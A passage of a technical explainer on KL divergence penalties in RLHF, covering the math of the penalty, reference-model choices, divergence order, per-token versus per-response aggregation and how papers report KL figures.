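# KL Divergence Penalties in RLHF: Definitions and Reporting Conventions

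## What a KL penalty is and why RLHF uses one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most RLHF systems include a KL penalty, a deduction from the training objective that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory for comparing two probability distributions, measures that movement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain the training as of 2026. Papers routinely report a KL figure or a penalty coefficient, but "KL" does not always refer to the same quantity.

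### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual RLHF procedure, which OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, produces the supervised model. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted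 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

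Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so nearly all the arithmetic below uses them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is something that chooses actions with certain probabilities, so the model in training is called the policy, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model, π_ref. In InstructGPT, the reference model was the supervised model with its weights frozen.

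### The divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The proof that it is never negative uses the fact that log u is at most u − 1 for any positive number u. This means −KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(Q/P) is at most Σ P·(Q/P − 1), which cannot exceed zero because the probabilities in Q add up to at most 1. If P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite.

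People often say "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, it is not a true distance. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and responses one token long. Let π_θ = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

KL(π_ref‖π_θ) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats

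The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), with the policy being trained, π_θ, on the left. The two log-ratios are 0.470 for token A and −0.916 for token B. A single log-ratio can be negative, even though the average under π_θ never is.

### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty in place, training maximises

J(π_θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward, E is the average over responses that the policy itself produces, and the coefficient β is a price: how much reward one nat of movement costs. This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. For one prompt, write out the average and pull −β to the front:

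J = −β · Σ π_θ(y) · [log (π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

The term r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the ratio, where it multiplies π_ref(y). The product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J = −β · KL(π_θ‖π*) + β · log Z. The last term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when π_θ equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes J.

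In the two-token example, suppose token A has a reward of 1 and token B has a reward of 0. The expected reward is then the probability of A.

| β | Probability of A under π* | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.72 | 0.800 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

At β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72, the optimum is the policy (0.8, 0.2) from above. Its objective is 0.8 − 0.72 × 0.193 ≈ 0.66. A policy that stays at (0.5, 0.5) has no penalty and scores 0.5. A policy that always picks A gets the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 0.693 nats lowers its objective to 0.5 as well.

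The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the coefficient β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under π_ref, and a response with zero probability under π_ref still has zero probability whatever its reward.

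Actual training may stop well short of π*. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) checked this using a small model and a known reward function. They estimated the optimal reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

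### Reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the training without a penalty. The language model continued excerpts from novels, and its reward was the log-odds of "positive" from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, it continued quite different excerpts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier scored such output at about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The policy had stopped producing coherent English, and the score no longer tracked the quality it was supposed to measure.

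The team then tried a plain entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The output was still gibberish. A small rearrangement of the penalty suggests why:

−KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = entropy of π_θ + E[log π_ref(y)]

The entropy term rewards variety of any sort, including nonsense. Only the other term pulls the model towards ordinary language, because it rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. In this project the penalty was even part of the task definition, since the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. An accident showed that the penalty keeps language fluent but does not correct a wrong reward. A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the resulting model wrote natural language but had learned to seek the lowest ratings,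 turning every prompt into sexually explicit text.

The reason RLHF papers stress most is that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores are less reliable on text unlike those responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one of two purposes of its KL term, and reports that when the term was weak enough, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, so there is no learned score to exploit in this way, and the justification for the penalty depends more on the other reasons.

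Stiennon and colleagues also used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing to a single mode. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this collapse follows from maximizing expected reward alone. If one response scores highest, the best policy gives that response every time, even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best translation or summary, but argue that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

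They address this by reading the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, so training with the penalty amounts to fitting π_θ to that posterior. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the divergence explains the recipe's success. This seems a convincing explanation of why the term belongs in the objective. It is less useful for choosing β, and they concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings.

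The last common reason for the penalty is to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training does not exercise. The evidence for this benefit is more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty and still saw performance fall on public language benchmarks, so they mixed in further training on the original pretraining text. Lambert reports a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the initial and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the loss of old skills very closely (R² = 0.96). Limiting drift from the initial model therefore makes sense. But the study measured the divergence in the opposite order from the usual penalty, and it attributed the milder forgetting in reinforcement learning to the model training on its own samples. Lambert says this resistance to forgetting is present even without a KL penalty, so it is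 unclear how much the penalty itself helps.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than language-model training. KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others developed from about 2007, studies agents that maximise a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a pretrained generator in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded the network for following rules of melody such as staying in key. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL(q‖p), where q is the new policy and p is the frozen one. Multiplying this by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β.

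The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. For comparison, the team trained a network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep what the network had learned from real music because they knew their rules didn't fully describe a good tune. Ziegler and colleagues, citing this work, applied the penalty to GPT-2 and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons, a combination that RLHF still uses.

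### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

The expected reward is an average over far too many responses to add up, so training estimates its gradient from samples. The model writes a response y, the response earns a total R, and the update follows the average of

(R − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Here b is a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Subtracting b reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, and R − b estimates the advantage.

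This formula is correct for responses sampled from the current π_θ, and training on such responses is called on-policy. But generating text is slow, so practitioners often take several update steps on one batch, or have separate machines generate text with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The responses then come from an older sampling policy, π_old, and the training is off-policy. Multiplying each term by the importance weight π_θ/π_old corrects the average, but the weights can become extreme.

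Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits this problem by clipping. With w for the importance weight of a token and A for its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Suppose π_old was (0.5, 0.5) and several steps on one batch have changed π_θ to (0.8, 0.2). The weight on token A is now 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With ε = 0.2, the clipped value is 1.2, and if A's advantage is positive, that sample adds nothing to the gradient. PPO normally takes its baseline from an extra network, the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) dropped the critic. They sampled several responses per prompt and used the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO; Shao and colleagues, 2024) also samples a group of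 responses. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

The 2017 PPO paper also contains a KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with the RLHF one. It measures the divergence between π_old and π_θ, and in the paper's experiments it worked less well than clipping. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) showed in *KLip-PPO* that a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. Both the PPO penalty and clipping limit how far the policy moves from π_old, but π_old is reset with every new batch, so many small updates within the clipping range can still add up to a large change. Only the penalty against π_ref measures the total change. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active on average in less than 5% of cases in their RLHF runs, and that removing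 it made no meaningful difference. They call the penalty against π_ref crucial, because without it the text loses coherence.

### What the name "KL" leaves open

A paper that reports "KL" without further detail leaves five choices for the reader to guess.

1. The models. One side is usually π_θ. The other may be the supervised model, a later checkpoint that has replaced it as the reference, or π_old.
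2. The order. In the two-token example it decides between 0.193 and 0.223 nats. Even accounts of PPO's own penalty disagree: Schulman and colleagues put π_old first, while *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) puts π_θ first.
3. The aggregation over tokens. If each of 100 tokens contributes 0.193 nats, the sum for the response is 19.3 and the average per token is 0.193.
4. The estimator. Training code works from the tokens that the model happened to sample. With the plain log-ratio, one draw from the example gives 0.470 or −0.916, and never the true 0.193. Other formulas give other values for the same draw.
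5. The placement. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the same estimator produces different gradients in the two positions.

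## Which two models are compared, and in which order

RLHF papers use "KL" for comparisons between four different pairs of models. Every pair includes the policy being trained, but a high value means something different for each pair.

| Pair | Usual form | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and frozen initial policy | KL(π_θ‖π_init) | Total movement since reinforcement learning began |
| Policy and moving reference | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Distance from a more recent version of the policy |
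| Policy and sampling policy | KL(π_old‖π_θ) | Movement since π_old wrote the current batch |
| Inference engine and trainer | KL(π_infer‖π_train) | Disagreement between two programs that run the same weights |

### The frozen initial policy

Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. each kept a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning and penalised KL(π_θ‖π_init). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as typical. Because the reference model stays the same throughout training, KL values from different points in one run are directly comparable.

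Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this divergence to track how far their models had moved. It rose throughout training, and without a KL penalty it grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would produce that pattern, because for small changes the divergence behaves like a squared distance, so moving twice as far quadruples it.

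### A reference that moves

When the reference is fixed, the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training on reasoning tasks, observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss in long runs, so that the updates shrank. The team therefore periodically copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and restarted the optimizer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing the reference every 400 steps in the first reinforcement learning stage, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses regular resets because its reward favours short answers, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. The resets keep each change small without tying the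 policy to its starting point.

In RLHF proper, the reference may change once per round of data collection. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, collecting new human judgements each time. The reference was the supervised model in the first round and the previous round's model in each later round. The coefficient was 0.1 throughout. A KL figure from the third round therefore measures distance from the second-round model and excludes all earlier movement.

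The two-token example shows how large the omission can be. The policy starts at π_init = (0.5, 0.5), token A has a reward of 1, token B has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Each round trains the policy to the optimum, then makes the result the reference for the next round.

| Round | Probability of A at the end | KL from that round's reference | KL from π_init |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
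| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 |

At the first reset, the penalised KL drops from 0.111 to zero, although the policy has not changed and is still 0.111 nats from where it began. By the end of round 3, the penalised KL is 0.031, while the distance from the initial policy is 0.502. The penalised KLs from the three rounds add up to only 0.209 (0.111 + 0.067 + 0.031), so a paper that resets its reference needs to report both the penalised KL and the distance from the initial policy. The second stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, for instance, ran for 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. If it also kept resetting the reference every 400 steps, the last reset came at step 1,600, and the final penalty measured only the last 100 steps of movement.

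Resets also change the effect of a given coefficient. Each round multiplies the odds of a response by another factor of exp(r/β), so after n complete rounds the optimum is proportional to π_init·exp(n·r/β). A fixed reference with coefficient β/n has the same optimum, which is why round 2 above ends at the 0.881 that β = 0.5 gave in the earlier table. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether lowering the coefficient could replace resets in RLHF, keeping the original reference and using β/i in iteration i. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but did not match resets. The paper attributes the difference to resets holding the policy near the region where the previous iteration found the reward model to be good, which a weaker penalty against the original model doesn't do. That seems plausible, since the two methods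 share an optimum only if every iteration converges, and they can take different paths to it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the route matters. In its constructed one-prompt example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. Plain policy-gradient training raises the expected reward at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty against the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy end near the optimum also permits the long detour. With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage because the policy moves only a short distance in each one. The example proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it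 happens in large language models. The matching guarantees for resets cover only simplified models that learn on top of frozen features.

The reference can also move continuously. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, updated at each step by

θ_ema ← η·θ_ema + (1 − η)·θ

with η slightly below 1. The reference then trails behind the policy. They work out the size of the gap under the assumption that the reward gradient and the curvature of the KL divergence barely change for a while. In a single direction of weight space, with learning rate α, reward gradient g and curvature λ, the gap settles at

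lag = α·g / (1 − η + α·β·λ)

If η = 1, the reference never moves, the lag becomes g/(β·λ), and the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. If η is below 1, the policy and reference keep moving at the same speed, a constant distance apart. The penalised KL then stays constant while the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. With η = 0.99, the reference covers 1% of the lag per step, so after 1,000 steps the policy is about ten lags from its starting point, and its KL from the initial policy is roughly a hundred times the penalised KL. This setup is stable only if α·β·λ is below 1 + η for the largest λ.

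A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the moving reference and a new KL estimator scored 53.9% on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, against 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. Because the training combined both changes, the gain can't be attributed to the reference alone. Zhang and Ba note that two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP, also used averaged references for alignment.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy from the previous iteration as the reference, written π_old, so that the policy can satisfy a KL constraint at each iteration and still move far from the initial checkpoint. The reference and the sampling policy are then the same model, and the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

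### The policy that generated the batch

This family of algorithms first used KL to limit how fast the policy changes. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 predecessor of PPO, puts an upper limit on the average KL(π_old‖π_θ) in each update. PPO's clipping serves the same purpose without computing a divergence. The sampling policy, π_old, comes first in the formula because it generated the responses in the batch, so training can average over them directly.

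The divergence between π_θ and π_old depends on how many updates use each batch of responses. DeepSeek-R1's training generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. At the first update, π_θ equals π_old and the divergence is zero. At the sixteenth, the policy has already been updated 15 times since the responses were generated. Many training programs log this divergence as "approximate KL". With a single update per batch, it stays near zero however far the policy has moved from π_init.

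Suppose the policy in the two-token example moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) in ten steps that each raise the log-odds of A by the same amount, and π_old is refreshed after every step. KL(π_old‖π_θ) is then about 0.002 nats for each step and 0.021 nats summed over all ten. But KL(π_init‖π_θ) at the end is 0.223 nats, more than ten times that sum.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their experiments, but they trained with PPO, whose objective implicitly penalises KL(π_old‖π). They warn that this differs from the distance from π_init that they plotted, though it indirectly makes that distance grow much more slowly. They add that the implicit penalty appeared to cause less exploitation of the reward model than an explicit KL penalty, and that they did not know why. "No KL penalty" in a paper therefore means no penalty against the reference, and the updates may still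 be restrained to a degree that varies a good deal. DeepSeek-R1's clipping parameter ε was 10, so a token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as likely as under π_old before clipping took effect, compared with 1.2 times at ε = 0.2.

The phrase "current policy" can mean either the model being updated, π_θ, or the model that generated the batch, π_old. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for them and points out that a program may sample from π_old while evaluating a KL term meant for π_θ. The error can be large. Suppose π_ref and π_old are both (0.5, 0.5) and π_θ has reached (0.8, 0.2). The true KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is 0.193. If a program averages the same log-ratios over the batch tokens, which came from π_old, it gets 0.5 × 0.470 + 0.5 × (−0.916) = −0.223. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so this average does not estimate the intended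 quantity. Importance weights can correct it.

### The trainer and the inference engine

Even with identical weights, the model that generates responses and the model being trained on them may assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Large training systems generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate software, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs round numbers differently and run their calculations in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two sets of probabilities token by token on one response from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and found clear differences. At some positions, the most likely token was different.

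The differences are small per token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a divergence from engine to trainer of 0.0008 nats per token for the standard vLLM engine, in a setting where a student model learns from a teacher model's evaluation of the student's own text. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, this adds up to 8 nats.

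Two separate effects are at work once the policy has also changed since the batch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *QaRL* (2026) both separate them by splitting the importance weight in two:

π_train(θ) / π_infer(θ_old) = [π_train(θ) / π_train(θ_old)] × [π_train(θ_old) / π_infer(θ_old)]

The left factor on the right-hand side is the effect of the update, and the right factor is the disagreement between the engine and the trainer. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.49, and the trainer gives it 0.50 under the same parameters and 0.80 after some updates, then the total weight of 1.63 is the product of 1.60 and 1.02. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect of outdated parameters grows with the size of the update, while the numerical discrepancy stays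 roughly constant. The symbol π_old is ambiguous because it can stand for the engine's probabilities or for the trainer's recalculation of them. The weight includes the numerical discrepancy only if π_old stands for the engine's probabilities.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, deliberately chose the engine's. For each response of T tokens, the training program computes the average

(1/T) · Σ log [π_old(token) / π_θ(token)]

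which is a one-response estimate of KL(π_old‖π_θ) per token. If this average exceeds a threshold δ and the response has a negative advantage, the program masks the response, meaning that it drops out of the policy-gradient term. An average of 0.1 means that the updated policy gives each token about 10% less probability than the engine did when it wrote the text. With δ = 0.05, a below-average response like this would drop out and an above-average one would stay. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that bad responses it would no longer write can mislead it. The company reports better stability in some training runs that were otherwise unstable. The mask leaves the KL penalty against π_ref in place, so this loss uses two divergences with different partners and for different purposes.

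The sampling method can widen the gap further. Top-p sampling, a common setting, discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the remaining tokens hold 95% of the probability, KL(π_infer‖π_train) is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats at that position, roughly 60 times the numerical discrepancy above. KL(π_train‖π_infer) is infinite, because the trainer gives some probability to tokens that the sampler can never produce. DeepSeek-V3.2's training recorded which tokens were discarded and excluded them from π_θ as well.

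### What the order changes

In most cases the order has a milder effect than that. With π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), it hardly matters until the policy has moved a long way:

| Probability of A under π_θ | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 2.761 |

The usual account is based on the last row. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), averages over the policy's outputs. If the policy stops producing token B, B almost disappears from the average, and the total can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.693. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over the reference's outputs, so B keeps its weight of one half and its log-ratio grows without limit. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, or modes. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it across both.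 Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, and Lambert uses these terms to explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that a forward penalty would keep a language model's answers more varied.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute that step. A single bell curve has to choose between peaks because it has no way to fit both. A more flexible model can fit both, and minimising either divergence all the way then gives the same result. The more important question is which distribution the training aims at. With a reverse penalty, that is the π* of the previous section. With a forward penalty it is

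π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are different targets, and either may have one peak or several. Following the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is also not the same as minimising a forward KL towards some fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition has no clear claim on it.

For the reverse penalty, they compare any two responses directly:

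log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the one with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. In most training with verifiable rewards, correct answers have equal rewards, so they keep their reference odds. A correct answer that starts out 15 times less likely than another stays that way at any β. When the response with the higher reward is less likely under the reference, β determines which of the two the trained policy favours. In one of the paper's simulations, the reference favoured a response with reward 0.75 (log-probability −4.05) over one with reward 1.0 (log-probability −5.95). The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did change its preference between β = 0.15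 and β = 0.10. The paper concludes that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

The forward formula gives less extreme odds. If the two responses with the 0.1 gap are the only ones available, a forward penalty at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 200 times as likely, compared with 10⁴³ times under the reverse penalty. The weaker response still gets only 0.5% of the probability. Both penalties keep the reference odds between equally good responses, so the forward penalty's extra coverage goes to worse responses, which is not the variety most people want. GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose raising the reward of good responses that are unlikely under the reference, by just enough to make all good responses equally probable at the optimum. This improved diversity with both the forward and the reverse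 penalty.

This argument is convincing about the optimum, but it assumes a model flexible enough to reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where that assumption fails, using bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the one before, and a reward of 1 for valid strings. With a reverse penalty at β = 0.02, 99.6% of the output was valid, but the policy had collapsed onto few strings and its forward KL from the target distribution was 5.86 nats. The bigram model with the best possible forward KL reached 0.95 nats, but only 43% of its output was valid. The old intuition holds in this case, including the loss of validity that comes with broader coverage. Large language models are far more flexible, but training may stop long before the optimum, so the order could still matter in practice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see the field's focus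 on the reverse KL as an oversight, and argue that other divergences could counter the loss of variety that appears when a model gets several attempts at a problem. By contrast, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues from theory that neither order prevents a model from settling on a single strategy. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the original, and lists the type of penalty among the factors that jointly determine the target.

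Both orders are useful as measurements, whichever one the penalty uses. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both KLs while training with a reverse penalty. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. The paper attributes the gap to lines of reasoning that the policy had dropped. A low reverse KL is therefore weak evidence that a model still covers what its reference could do.

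### Conflicting names

Papers name the two orders inconsistently, so only a formula with both arguments written out settles which one is meant. Most authors, including Lambert, GX-Chen and colleagues, and Zhang and Ba, call KL(π_θ‖π_ref) the reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, treat it as the ordinary direction and use "reverse-KL" for KL(π_ref‖π_θ). They criticise a popular way of coding the penalty because it "incidentally minimizes reverse-KL divergence" when it was supposed to minimise KL(π_θ‖π_ref). A reader used to the majority convention would take this as confirmation that the code works.

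Descriptive labels are also used inconsistently. "Zero-forcing" usually refers to KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is infinite if the policy gives any probability to something the reference rules out. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to KL(π_ref‖π_θ), while saying in the same sentence that this divergence encourages the policy to cover everything the reference covers. The word "from" doesn't reliably indicate the order either. Gao and colleagues describe KL(π‖π_init) as the divergence "from the initial policy to the optimized policy", although the initial policy is second in the formula. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the "forward KL from" the target has the target first.

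## Per token or per response: summing, averaging and masking

Each token in a response has its own log-ratio. Papers that compare the same two models in the same order can still report very different KLs because they combine these log-ratios differently.

### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. With y_<t for the tokens before position t,

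log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's original RLHF code, includes an example with the prompt "usually" and the three-token response ", he would". An update changes the log-probabilities of the three response tokens from −3.321, −4.998 and −3.869 to −3.653, −5.041 and −3.234. The log-ratios are −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635. They add up to 0.261, so the response as a whole has become about 30% more likely.

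The sequence KL is the average of this sum over responses drawn from π_θ. At any one position, with the earlier tokens held fixed, the next token comes from π_θ(·|x, y_<t). The average of its log-ratio is therefore the KL between the two next-token distributions. Applying this at every position gives the chain rule:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ} [ Σ_t KL(π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t)) ]

Tang and Munos state the rule for responses of random length, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes a proof.

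The expected sum of per-token KLs depends on which model generated the earlier tokens. Suppose responses are two tokens long and the reference always gives A and B equal probability. For the first token, the policy gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2, which contributes 0.193 nats. After an A, the policy matches the reference. After a B, its probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, a divergence of 0.495 nats. The policy samples B first 20% of the time, so the sequence KL is 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.495 = 0.292 nats. In text sampled from the reference, B comes first half the time, and the same calculation gives 0.440 nats, which is not the KL between the two models in either direction.

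### What length does to a KL curve

No term in the chain rule is negative, so longer responses generally have a larger KL. If training lengthens the average response from 500 to 2,000 tokens while the divergence stays at 0.002 nats per token, the sequence KL rises from 1 to 4 nats, although the policy is no further from the reference at a typical position. A reward for brevity can lower the sequence KL while the policy is still moving away from the reference. The average per token also depends on length. If a policy learns to add 900 tokens of boilerplate to a 100-token answer, and the reference would have continued in much the same way, the average falls by a factor of about ten. Gao and colleagues mention that very long answers, where short ones would have been better, were a problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. A KL curve is therefore much easier to interpret next to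 a curve of response length.

The choice between summing and averaging KL over tokens barely mattered in the earliest RLHF work. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's 2019 code sampled 24 tokens per response in the stylistic tasks and kept going after an end-of-text token, so the sum was always 24 times the average. OpenAI's later summarisation code stopped at the end-of-text token, so response lengths varied.

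Old rules of thumb for KL don't carry over to long responses. The 2019 code set a target of 6 nats per response, or 0.25 nats per token. Over a 10,000-token reasoning response, 6 nats is only 0.0006 nats per token, less than the 0.0008 produced by numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer in the previous section. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends a KL between 0 and 10, and its suggested settings cap responses at 32 tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes a gradual rise to between 2 and 5 as healthy and anything above 10 as unhealthy, but warns that thresholds vary with the model and the task. These ranges only make sense for KL summed over a response, since an average of 5 nats per token would mean that the policy typically gives its own tokens about 150 times the probability that the reference gives them.

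### Three averages of the same two responses

Suppose a batch contains two responses, one with 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10 nats, and the other with 900 tokens and a total log-ratio of 9 nats.

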